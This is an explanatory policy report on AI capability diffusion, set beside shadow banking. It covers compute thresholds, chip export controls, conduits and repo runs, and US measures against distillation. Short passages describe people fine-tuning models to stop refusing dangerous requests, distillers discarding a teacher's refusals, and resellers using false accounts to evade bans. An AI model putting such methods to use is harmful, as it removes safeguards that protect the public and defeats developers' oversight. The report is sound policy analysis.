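# How AI capability spreads outside official oversight, and the comparison with shadow banking

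## What AI oversight measures and what it leaves out

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI ability from the developer that first had it to others. It can happen openly, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, or less visibly, as when a firm trains its own model on answers it has collected from a rival's model. Governments that supervise advanced AI mostly count large training runs, large developers and shipments of advanced chips. An uncounted channel is a route by which an ability can reach a new holder without appearing in these counts, or while appearing only in part.

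Bank regulators faced a similar gap before 2007, as shadow banking (bank-like lending funded by short-term borrowing) grew outside bank regulation. How similar the two cases are depends a good deal on how the AI counts work, and understanding those counts requires a few basic concepts.

### Models and the ways they spread

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what the model produces from any given input. In training, a developer runs text through the model in small units called tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Leading developers do this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

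Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the model. Customers receive only the model's outputs, and the developer can monitor traffic and cut off a customer's access. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers cannot take back downloaded copies or see what people do with them.

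Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples and with far less computing than the original training took. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to read clinical notes better, while someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The result is a new model, called a fine-tune, that gets most of its ability from the old one.

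Distillation does not require access to the original model's weights. A firm writes or gathers a large set of questions, sends them to a strong model (the teacher), stores the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. An API account provides enough access, whether it is with the developer or with a proxy reseller, a firm that resells API access to customers the developer does not serve.

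A developer also does not have to own chips. It can rent time on them from cloud companies or from compute rental brokers, which are firms that obtain chips or chip time and rent it to others, often across borders. The chips and the customer can be in different countries.

Models also spread through research. Developers give universities and outside testers access that ordinary customers lack, and researchers share files with each other. Other sites, called mirrors, host copies of published weights and datasets.

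### Training runs

The unit for measuring a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A standard estimate of the total needs two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from what the chips do with each token. To make a prediction they use every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations per parameter. To work out how each weight should change, they pass back through the model at about twice that cost, which adds 4. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those N is the part in use.)

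The estimate agrees with official figures. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, one of the European Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion training tokens and a total of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by 6 gives the same total.

Training a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another two trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the 10²⁵ threshold in EU law.

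The same total can be calculated from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that peak, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law treats a model as needing oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model above that figure is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to carry systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as its working test for whether a model is general-purpose at all. Meeting that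 test brings lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give practical reasons for measuring training computation rather than ability. Nobody can draw up a precise list of the abilities that would qualify a model, whereas training computation combines model size and data in one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes in the same passage that the number is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities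 or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, but it does this case by case, and somebody has to notice the model first.

The American thresholds are ten times higher and leave less room for judgement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. By the formula, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed this threshold. The law also covers developers who have begun a training run and intend to exceed the threshold, so they have to estimate the total in advance. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the definition, however capable it is.

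New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the amendments dropped many provisions, including one that had included models distilled from a frontier model in the definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The act applies from 1 January 2027. Developers can already register through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which also gives 2027 as the starting year for a similar law in Illinois.

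Critics in Brussels have mostly complained that the EU threshold covers too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, the article reported, but it would not commit to doing so. Raising the threshold would leave more of the diffusion described here uncounted, while lowering it would cover many developers who pose little risk.

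### Company size

California and New York sort developers by revenue as well. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and has fairly light duties. They must publish a short transparency report when releasing the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

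New York requires somewhat more of the large developers. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), they must file an ownership statement and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. Only they face the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The revenue test applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or begun a training run meant to pass that figure, so its only effect is to excuse some of these developers from duties. A firm with $50 billion in revenue and no such model or run of its own has no duties under either law, even if it runs a very capable fine-tuned version of another developer's model.

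California's legislators knew they were leaving something out. Their findings set the aim of following the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and then grant that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. That is a defensible order in which to do things, provided the state would notice when the day came. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, describes SB 53 as a means of generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The duty to produce that evidence falls on frontier developers. The law obliges nobody to report on the smaller companies that the findings mention, although they are the ones on whom a later law would turn. (Reports about models below the frontier are welcome, the statute adds, but voluntary.)

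### Chip shipments

The remaining measure applies to hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has progressively tightened export controls on advanced chips, chiefly to keep companies headquartered in China from getting the computing power they would need to build frontier models. The controls measure a chip's power in total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. If it can perform twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time, the TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a maker cannot lower the figure by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision.

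Exporters of chips above the control level need a licence for certain destinations, so officials learn about a chip when it is about to cross a border or change hands, but they learn much less about how it is used afterwards. A chip in a Malaysian data centre can serve a customer in Kuala Lumpur in the morning and one in Shenzhen in the afternoon, and for years the shipment record would have been the same whichever customer it served. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that, from 19 November 2026, requires licences for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), presented the change as closing a way round the limits on physical shipment.

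### The channels against the counts

Distillation is the clearest example of an ability passing from one model to another while the measured compute stays small. If a firm trains an existing 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, the formula gives 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one part in 200,000 of the European threshold. Adding the smaller model's original training, on perhaps 15 trillion tokens, brings the total to 7.2 × 10²³, still about one-fourteenth of the threshold. The teacher may have taken 10²⁶ operations to train, but under the California definition none of them count toward the student's total. A very large student would pass the threshold through its own training, so some distillation is counted, but only as a large training run, with no record of where the ability came from.

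Oversight rules account for fine-tunes slightly better. Both state laws add the computation used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, and Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether New York's law then applies to them. This matters only for the few models near or above 10²⁶ operations. According to Freshfields, the European rule makes the modifier responsible only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Most fine-tunes use a tiny fraction of that.

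Training counts toward a threshold whether the machines are rented or owned. The thresholds don't cover the rental itself or any run too small to reach them. The chip controls now cover some of the largest rentals.

Research access and mirrored copies of models fall almost entirely outside these rules. Giving a frontier model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation is not "deployment" under either the California or the New York law, so it triggers no transparency report. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities (California does not), and the European definition excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Copying a model file involves no training or movement of chips. The November export rule removed the American export category for model weights, which the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce. The theft of a frontier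 model's weights is not in itself a critical safety incident in California or New York unless it results in death or bodily injury.

In the table, "partly counted" means that a measure catches some cases of a channel, usually the largest. "Not counted" means that it catches none, or only cases that another measure already catches. No cell is marked simply "counted". The company-size column is empty because the revenue test only narrows the group that already meets the training threshold.

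| Channel | Training runs | Company size | Chip shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Partly counted: only students whose own training passes a threshold | Not counted | Not counted |
| Fine-tunes of open weights | Partly counted: only with a very large original model or a very large modification | Not counted | Not counted |
| Rented computing | Partly counted: only runs above a threshold, with no record of the rental | Not counted | Partly counted since November 2026 |
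| Research access and mirrors | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

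## How bank regulators lost sight of shadow banking

Before 2007, bank supervisors also relied on a count. They knew what loans a bank had on its books and required its owners to put up money in proportion. What a bank does explains why supervisors wanted this count and how so much lending escaped it.

A bank uses deposits that can be withdrawn on any day to fund loans such as mortgages, which may take thirty years to repay. This usually causes no trouble, because few depositors want their cash at the same time and the bank can lend out most of it. But if depositors start to doubt the bank and rush to withdraw, it cannot collect on its mortgages in time, and selling them in a hurry brings a poor price. Depositors at the back of the queue may get nothing. So anyone who expects a run has good reason to withdraw early, even if the bank's loans are sound.

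Governments have mostly stopped such runs with two promises. Deposit insurance pays depositors if the bank fails, and the central bank lends to banks that are short of cash. Both make it easier for a bank to take risks, since insured depositors have little reason to care what it does with their money. Capital requirements counteract this. Capital is roughly the owners' own money, and it absorbs the first losses. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) gives the usual argument for requiring it, which is that a failing bank harms other banks and the wider economy, and because its owners do not bear that harm, they borrow more than is good for everyone else. The requirement came to about 8 per cent of an ordinary loan, so a bank with $10 billion of such loans needed about $800 million of capital and could borrow the rest.

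### Bank-like lending outside the banks

Deposit insurance has a limit, so the largest holders of cash were not fully covered, and their number was growing. Gorton and Metrick (2012) report in *Securitized banking and the run on repo* that the average American industrial firm held 23 per cent of its assets in cash by 2006, up from 10.5 per cent in 1980. Pension funds and local governments also had large sums to deposit. All of them wanted something like a bank account that was safe, paid a little interest and let them withdraw their money the next day.

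A money market fund pools investors' cash, buys short-term debt with it and aims to keep each share worth one dollar, so that investors can treat the shares as money. Before the crisis, no public insurance covered the shares.

Repo, short for repurchase agreement, offered another. In Gorton and Metrick's example, an investor pays a bank $80 for a bond worth $100, and the bank agrees to buy it back later, perhaps the next day, for $88. This is in effect a loan. The extra $8 is interest, at 10 per cent (real rates were far lower), and the $20 gap between the bond's value and the loan is the haircut, here 20 per cent. If the bank fails to buy the bond back, the investor can keep or sell it without waiting for a bankruptcy court. The bond therefore protects the investor much as insurance protects a small depositor, provided that the bond holds its value.

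Investment banks, which took no ordinary deposits, depended on repo loans. The largest American ones funded roughly half their assets this way, and Lehman Brothers had to borrow tens or hundreds of billions of dollars through repo every day to open for business. The assets of broker-dealers, the securities firms at the centre of this market, grew from less than 5 per cent of commercial banks' assets in 1990 to nearly 25 per cent in 2007.

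Shadow banks differ from ordinary banks in that they have no explicit access to central bank loans or public guarantees, according to *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010). An ordinary bank handles every stage of lending itself, while the shadow system divided the stages among a chain of firms. A finance company might make a car loan or a mortgage, a second firm might hold it for a while, a broker-dealer might bundle it with thousands of others into bonds, and a money market fund at the end of the chain might supply the cash. Poor loans generally needed longer chains, because they took more repackaging to become something a cautious fund would buy.

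Much of this was outside the regulatory perimeter, the line between firms or activities that a regulator supervises and those it does not. But the line was blurred, because ordinary banks owned many of the repackaged loans and backed others, most clearly those held by conduits.

### How a conduit worked

A conduit was a shell company that a bank set up to hold loans and bonds, typically ones with three to five years to run. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a short-term IOU secured on those assets, mostly to money market funds. The paper usually fell due within 30 days, and the conduit then sold new paper to pay off the old. Like a bank, it was funding long-term assets with short-term debt, and it faced the same danger. If buyers stayed away for a month, it could not repay what it owed.

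Investors bought the paper because the sponsoring bank guaranteed it, and the capital the bank had to hold depended on the type of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay maturing paper whatever had happened to the assets. Supervisors reasonably treated this as equivalent to owning the assets and required the full 8 per cent. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Supervisors assumed this covered only a temporary shortage of buyers, not bad loans, and required no capital for it until 2004.

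The weak point was the definition of default, which banks wrote into the contracts themselves, usually as a credit rating below investment grade or a share of missed payments above a set level. Both measures changed slowly, and half the outstanding paper matured within 28 days, so investors who saw trouble coming could almost always collect their money before the assets were officially in default. The liquidity guarantee therefore covered nearly the same losses as the credit guarantee, without the capital requirement.

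Accountants nearly closed the gap after the energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts in vehicles built much like conduits, went bankrupt in 2001. In response, the American accounting standards board moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets, and growth in conduit paper stalled. Then in July 2004 four federal bank regulators ruled that banks could leave conduit assets out of their risk-based capital calculation even where accountants required them on the balance sheet. A bank had to treat only 10 per cent of its liquidity guarantee as a loan. The figures below show the effect on a bank with $10 billion of ordinary loans.

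| Where the loans were | Amount that counted | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | $10 billion | $800 million |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before the 2004 rule | Nothing | Nothing |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, after the 2004 rule | $1 billion | $80 million |

Moving the loans after 2004 freed $720 million of the bank's capital, enough to support another $9 billion of loans on its own books. The bank still bore nearly all the risk on the first $10 billion. If those loans lost 5 per cent of their value, the bank would lose $500 million, more than six times the capital it held against them.

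The 2004 rule raised the charge from nothing to a tenth of the full amount. But banks had feared the full charge, and they expanded quickly once regulators made the lower one permanent. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

American banks also had to pass a cruder test, which compared capital with total assets and ignored how risky the assets were. Conduits on a bank's balance sheet counted toward that total. But under the accounting rules, a bank could remove a conduit from its balance sheet by selling the conduit's "expected loss" to someone else, and this loss was tiny because past default rates were so low. One industry estimate was a tenth of one per cent of the assets, or $10 million for the $10 billion conduit. Citibank restructured conduits with about $93 billion of paper in this way and kept less than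 $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

Acharya and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that banks built conduits to save capital. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity for their size made more use of liquidity-guaranteed paper, but there was no such pattern for credit-guaranteed paper, which saved no capital. Two countries are a small sample, and banks short of equity may have differed in other ways.

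Conduits earned their sponsors about 10 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent), or $10 million on $10 billion of assets. By the paper's estimate, holding full capital against those assets would have cost about 40 basis points, or $40 million, so the sponsors would have lost money. The earnings figure comes from only two banks' disclosures, but actual earnings would have to be about four times as high for sponsors to break even while holding full capital.

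Commercial banks sponsored about three-quarters of all commercial paper issued by conduits, so most of this lending stayed within firms that supervisors already visited, even though it no longer counted toward the banks' capital requirements. By contrast, some AI capability spreads without a sponsor whom anyone could question, as when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights.

### August 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 10 basis points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate to 150 basis points above it. Money market funds stopped renewing the paper they held. Conduit paper outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December, and its average time to maturity fell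 from 32 days to 15 as lenders sought to get their money back sooner.

The banks then had to honour their guarantees. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had core capital of $1.3 billion and had sponsored conduits with $12.5 billion of commercial paper. If the bank had held the conduits' assets on its own books, it would have needed about $1 billion of capital for them, or four-fifths of its core capital. It was the first bank to need a bailout, eight days after the BNP Paribas announcement. Citigroup, the largest sponsor, had $92.7 billion of conduit paper and $90.9 billion of core capital, so it could absorb the losses for longer.

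Investors lost little. By the end of 2008, conduits had defaulted on only 2.5 per cent of the paper outstanding in July 2007, and on none of the paper with a credit or liquidity guarantee. The defaults were all in conduits with weaker backing, such as structured investment vehicles, which also issued longer-term debt that no bank guaranteed. Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion and outside investors between $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion. They assumed loss rates of 5 and 15 per cent because nobody published the actual ones, but the rate does not much affect how losses were split between sponsors and investors.

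Regulators had required banks to hold at least ten times as much capital against credit guarantees as against liquidity guarantees, but during the run investors regarded the two as equally good. After 9 August, there was no statistically significant evidence that conduits with liquidity guarantees found it harder to sell paper than those with credit guarantees.

### The run on repo

A run on repo happens without a queue, when lenders raise the haircut (lend less against the same collateral) and the borrower has to find the difference. A bank that could borrow $100 against a $100 bond in January but only $80 in June has lost $20 of funding, just as if a depositor had withdrawn it.

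Gorton and Metrick tracked haircuts on several classes of privately issued bonds. The average haircut rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 per cent in late 2008, and lenders stopped accepting some classes altogether. As an illustration, they take a repo market of $10 trillion, in which banks can borrow the whole amount at a zero haircut. At 20 per cent, banks are $2 trillion short and must raise new capital or sell bonds. Heavy selling lowers prices, which makes lenders more nervous and increases haircuts further. The trouble spread to bonds backed by student loans and credit cards, which had nothing to do with housing. The prices of these bonds moved much more closely with a measure of banks' fear of lending to each other than with an index of subprime mortgages.

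Bear Stearns lost repo funding in March 2008. Lehman Brothers failed that September, and investors then ran on money market funds. The panic subsided only after the government and the Federal Reserve replaced private loans and guarantees with public ones.

The International Capital Market Association, a trade body for the securities industry, has criticised the haircut figures, finding "fundamental flaws" in the calibration of the model. The average does give every class of bond equal weight, so a minor class on which lending stopped counts for as much as a major one on which it continued. A haircut index of 50 per cent therefore does not mean that half of all repo lending vanished.

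Estimates of the money withdrawn are a better guide, although they have also changed. *Who Ran on Repo?* (Gorton, Metrick and Ross, 2020) puts the fall in net repo funding for American banks and broker-dealers at about $900 billion between the second quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009, more than half the total. An earlier version of the paper gave $1.3 trillion. Either sum is large enough to endanger firms that needed fresh loans every morning. But the estimates still differed by $400 billion after economists had spent years studying the episode, which suggests that the data were poor.

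### What the official figures recorded

In the 2012 revision of their paper, Pozsar and colleagues estimated that shadow banking liabilities reached nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with about $14 trillion for traditional banks. This comparison overstates the size of the shadow system. If a conduit buys a mortgage bond and a money market fund buys the conduit's paper, the same loan is counted three times. The total also includes the debts and guaranteed securities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, which operated openly. Pozsar and colleagues warn against reading the total as the amount of credit that reached borrowers.

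Nearly all the data used to describe shadow banking came from the Flow of Funds, the Federal Reserve's quarterly account of who lends to whom in the American economy. The Federal Reserve was already publishing most of this information before the term "shadow banking" appeared in 2007.

In *Financial Statistics for the United States and the Crisis*, Eichner, Kohn and Palumbo (2015) looked back at what a careful reader of such accounts could have noticed in time. Some signs were plain: households were net lenders of about $200 billion a year in the 1980s and 1990s, but net borrowers of nearly as much a year from 2000 to 2007. Commercial paper issued by conduits and broker-dealers' net repo borrowing both grew fast after 2004.

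The Flow of Funds accounts were much worse at showing how fragile the borrowing was. Broker-dealers reported their repo borrowing net of their repo lending. A firm that borrowed $50 billion overnight and lent $45 billion to hedge funds would report only $5 billion, but in a panic it would have to repay the full $50 billion even if the hedge funds could not repay their $45 billion. One estimate put gross repo at about $10 trillion at the end of 2007, more than seven times the net figure in the accounts.

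A reader also could not see what secured the loans. Around 1990 the collateral was almost entirely Treasury and government agency securities, which tend to rise in price when investors are frightened. By 2007 their share had fallen to about a third, according to some estimates, and mortgage-backed bonds had replaced some of them. Conduits had similarly shifted from unpaid business invoices and ordinary asset-backed bonds towards securities made from subprime loans, but the totals for conduit paper did not show this.

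The metrics supervisors used had made this worse. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert failed in 1990, the common conclusion was that it had relied too much on unsecured short-term borrowing. Regulators began to track this type of borrowing, so firms kept it low and borrowed through repo instead. Bear Stearns still described this approach to shareholders as prudent in its annual report for 2006.

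Eichner and colleagues conclude that aggregate figures, like grainy satellite pictures, are good for deciding where to look more closely. Kohn, a co-author, sat on the Federal Reserve's board throughout the boom, so the paper is partly an insider's account of what policymakers could have known. He and his colleagues concede that policymakers noticed the new financial vehicles and were reassured by their belief that the risks had been spread widely.

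Poor data is a weak excuse for losing sight of conduits. The Federal Reserve published the amount of commercial paper outstanding every week. Moody's, the rating agency, issued a quarterly list of conduits with their sponsors and guarantees, which Acharya and colleagues used to count 301 conduits with $1.24 trillion of paper on 1 January 2007. Bank of America's 2004 annual report listed $45.4 billion of conduit assets off its balance sheet and $7.7 billion on it.

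The bank capital ratio hid the problem because conduits existed to keep it looking healthy. Among the large banks in the study, conduit activity had no reliable relation to the standard ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets, but it was reliably related to the ratio of equity to total assets, which requires no judgement about risk. Total assets at these banks also rose from 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 to 2.2 times in 2006, so their balance sheets were growing faster than the risk-weighted assets used in the standard ratio.

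Complete figures for the repo market, however, really were missing. The Federal Reserve collected data from the 19 primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with it, and in March 2008 they reported financing $4.5 trillion of securities through repo. Gorton and Metrick estimate that the whole market was around $10 trillion, but they concede that nobody knows its exact size.

Even less was known about the lenders. At the end of 2006, the Flow of Funds showed almost $900 billion of repo borrowing with no matching lender. *Interpreting Repo Statistics in the Flow of Funds Accounts* traces about $600 billion of this to a netting error in the bank figures, and attributes the rest mainly to securities lenders whose repo the accounts left out. The gap was therefore smaller than it looked, but it still made the run harder to understand. The 2012 version of *Who Ran on Repo?* identified foreign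 financial institutions, hedge funds and other unregulated pools of cash as the main lenders to pull out. Gorton and colleagues warn that data from regulated firms alone would miss the most important parts of the run.

During this period, the Federal Reserve stopped publishing M3, its broadest measure of money, which consisted of cash, bank deposits, money market fund shares, some repo and some dollar deposits held abroad. In the notice *Discontinuance of M3* (2005), the board explained that M3 gave no information about the economy beyond what the narrower measure M2 provided, that it had played no part in monetary policy for years, and that collecting the data cost more than it was worth. Publication ended on 23 March 2006. Figures for money market funds continued, but the repo series ended with M3.

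The Federal Reserve's M3 series had never covered the part of the repo market that failed, so ending the series did not remove that part from regulators' view. According to the last full figures from the Federal Reserve (2006), M3 stood at $10.2 trillion in December 2005, of which repo made up $564 billion. The repo figure counted only borrowing by depository institutions against government and agency securities, and it excluded lending by money market funds. A loan from a money market fund to Lehman Brothers against subprime mortgage bonds fell outside it on all three counts. The figure had grown by 19 per cent in three years, which was unlikely to have caused alarm, while the whole repo market roughly doubled between 2002 and 2007.

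The survey behind the series ended too. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2006) records that 562 institutions had been filling it in, some weekly and some only once a year. Each return had a single item and took about half an hour. Together the returns took 2,615 hours a year, somewhat more than one person's full-time job. The Federal Reserve invited comments on the plan to drop the survey and received none. To be useful in 2007, the survey would also have had to cover investment banks and mortgage bonds.

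## The case for bringing the missing channels under oversight

A conduit let a bank take on the risk of a loan without holding the capital that supervisors would otherwise have required. Some American companies, officials and researchers think distillation gives AI developers a similar way around chip controls, because a firm that cannot buy enough advanced chips can still gain much of the capability other firms built with theirs by training on the outputs of those firms' models. They want the government to close this gap.

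Supporters of bringing these channels under oversight include Anthropic and OpenAI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, members of Congress from both parties, and two think tanks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Their main worry is China. They have focused on distillation, so most of their proposals cover rented chips and open weights only where a distiller uses them.

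### From costly chips to cheap copies

Chip controls rest on the belief that advanced AI is expensive to build. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, testified that China's shortage of advanced chips is "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve estimate that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. The duties that California and New York place on large developers depend on a similar belief, that only a few very rich firms can build a dangerous model and so a law covering those firms covers most of the danger.

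Distillation makes it much cheaper for the second firm to acquire an ability, because the teacher model does work that would otherwise require skilled people or a lot of computing. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman, 2026) describes this work. The firm can have the teacher write training examples, clean and grade data the firm already holds, and rank pairs of answers to show the student model which is better. It can also ask the teacher to set out its reasoning and train the student on the steps.

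*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, as saying that China could stay six to twelve months behind American firms for "5 to 10% of the spend". That is a politician's estimate, and even if it is right, the cost is large. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than $18 billion on research computing since 2024, according to Epoch AI figures in IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), and 5% of that is more than $900 million.

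The companies have had trouble stopping this themselves. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so distillers there go through proxy resellers, which spread the traffic over thousands of false accounts and mix it with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic bans an account, another replaces it within hours. IAPS points out that resellers earn more when they sell more access. It also presumes that the Chinese firms knew they were breaking the terms of service and carried on because getting caught had almost no consequences for them.

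The copies also tend to have weaker safeguards. A distiller chooses which questions to ask and which answers to keep, so it can leave out the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests, and the original developer's monitoring doesn't cover the copy. Wildeford and Bearman also worry about the effect on American firms, several of which judge a release by its "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds to what is already available. Once a capable Chinese model with few safeguards is available, an American release adds less danger by this measure, so the firm can justify a looser release.

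If all this is right, controls on chips and large developers lose much of their effect, while the firms that obey them still bear the cost. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, describes distillation as a loophole in the chip controls. IAPS says only that distillation partly circumvents them, because, as Anthropic has acknowledged, distilling at scale still takes substantial computing. This weaker claim helps the case for sanctions, because a distiller that needs chips can be threatened with losing access to them.

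Much of the urgency comes from the risk that the copies may end up in Chinese and Russian military systems. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* traces a path from resellers to student models, then through open weights to state systems. Chinese military buyers have signed dozens of contracts for systems built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Russian developers have adapted Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. Both militaries would have had Chinese models to use even without distillation, so the damage depends on how much distillation improved those models.

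### What they want the government to do

OpenAI has suggested fairly mild measures, such as sharing intelligence about extraction campaigns and developing best practices for defence. A pattern of requests that looks innocent to one developer may be easy to recognise once several share what they have seen. But concerns about antitrust law have limited what competitors share, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Cybersecurity firms once had the same concerns. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said they did not see antitrust law as an obstacle to sharing information about threats, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption.

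In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill to create a similar exemption for AI (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Companies could share information about AI security risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they gave written notice first, and the Attorney General could go to court to stop abuses. Agreements to hold back products go well beyond distillation and are the sort of thing antitrust law exists to prevent. Google has endorsed the bill. Its sponsors modelled it on a 2015 law, which was due to expire in December 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

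The think tanks also want penalties, starting with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. To list a firm, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, and they would normally refuse licences to supply it. A laboratory that used distillation to extract abilities from American models would therefore lose legal access to American chips.

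Just Security's first article proposes going further in stages. If listing did not work, the president would bar American cloud companies from renting training capacity to the listed laboratories, and then block the laboratories' property and transactions. The article concedes that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that the later stages would disrupt firms and governments that already use Chinese AI.

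IAPS would also consider sanctions under a 2022 law against trade secret theft, which could apply to the resellers. Just Security prefers other powers, because nobody knows whether a court would treat a large collection of a model's answers as a trade secret. Wildeford and Bearman want AI companies to apply know-your-customer (KYC) checks to heavy API users, much as banks verify customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

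### NSTM-4

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, released a National Security and Technology Memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, principally in China, to distil American models. The memorandum commits the administration to do four things:

- share information with American AI companies about the campaigns, including the tactics and the actors involved
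- help the companies coordinate their defences with each other
- develop best practices with industry for detecting and countering distillation
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

Kratsios's memorandum recognises that developers use distillation legitimately, including to make open-weight models. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he also conceded that distilled copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, though foreign firms can sell them for less and deliberately strip out security protocols.

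The last commitment is the vaguest, and the memorandum names no offenders, as Defense One (2026) reported. IAPS's follow-up memo, also called *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), notes that the memorandum makes no link to chip export controls, does not address chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and does not state which legal powers the government would use. The export rule that took effect in November deals with part of the rental problem.

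In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3, and of switching between access methods to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that he did not explain how the government knew.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

H.R. 8283 would turn some of the promises in NSTM-4 into legal duties. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the bill on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to none a week later.

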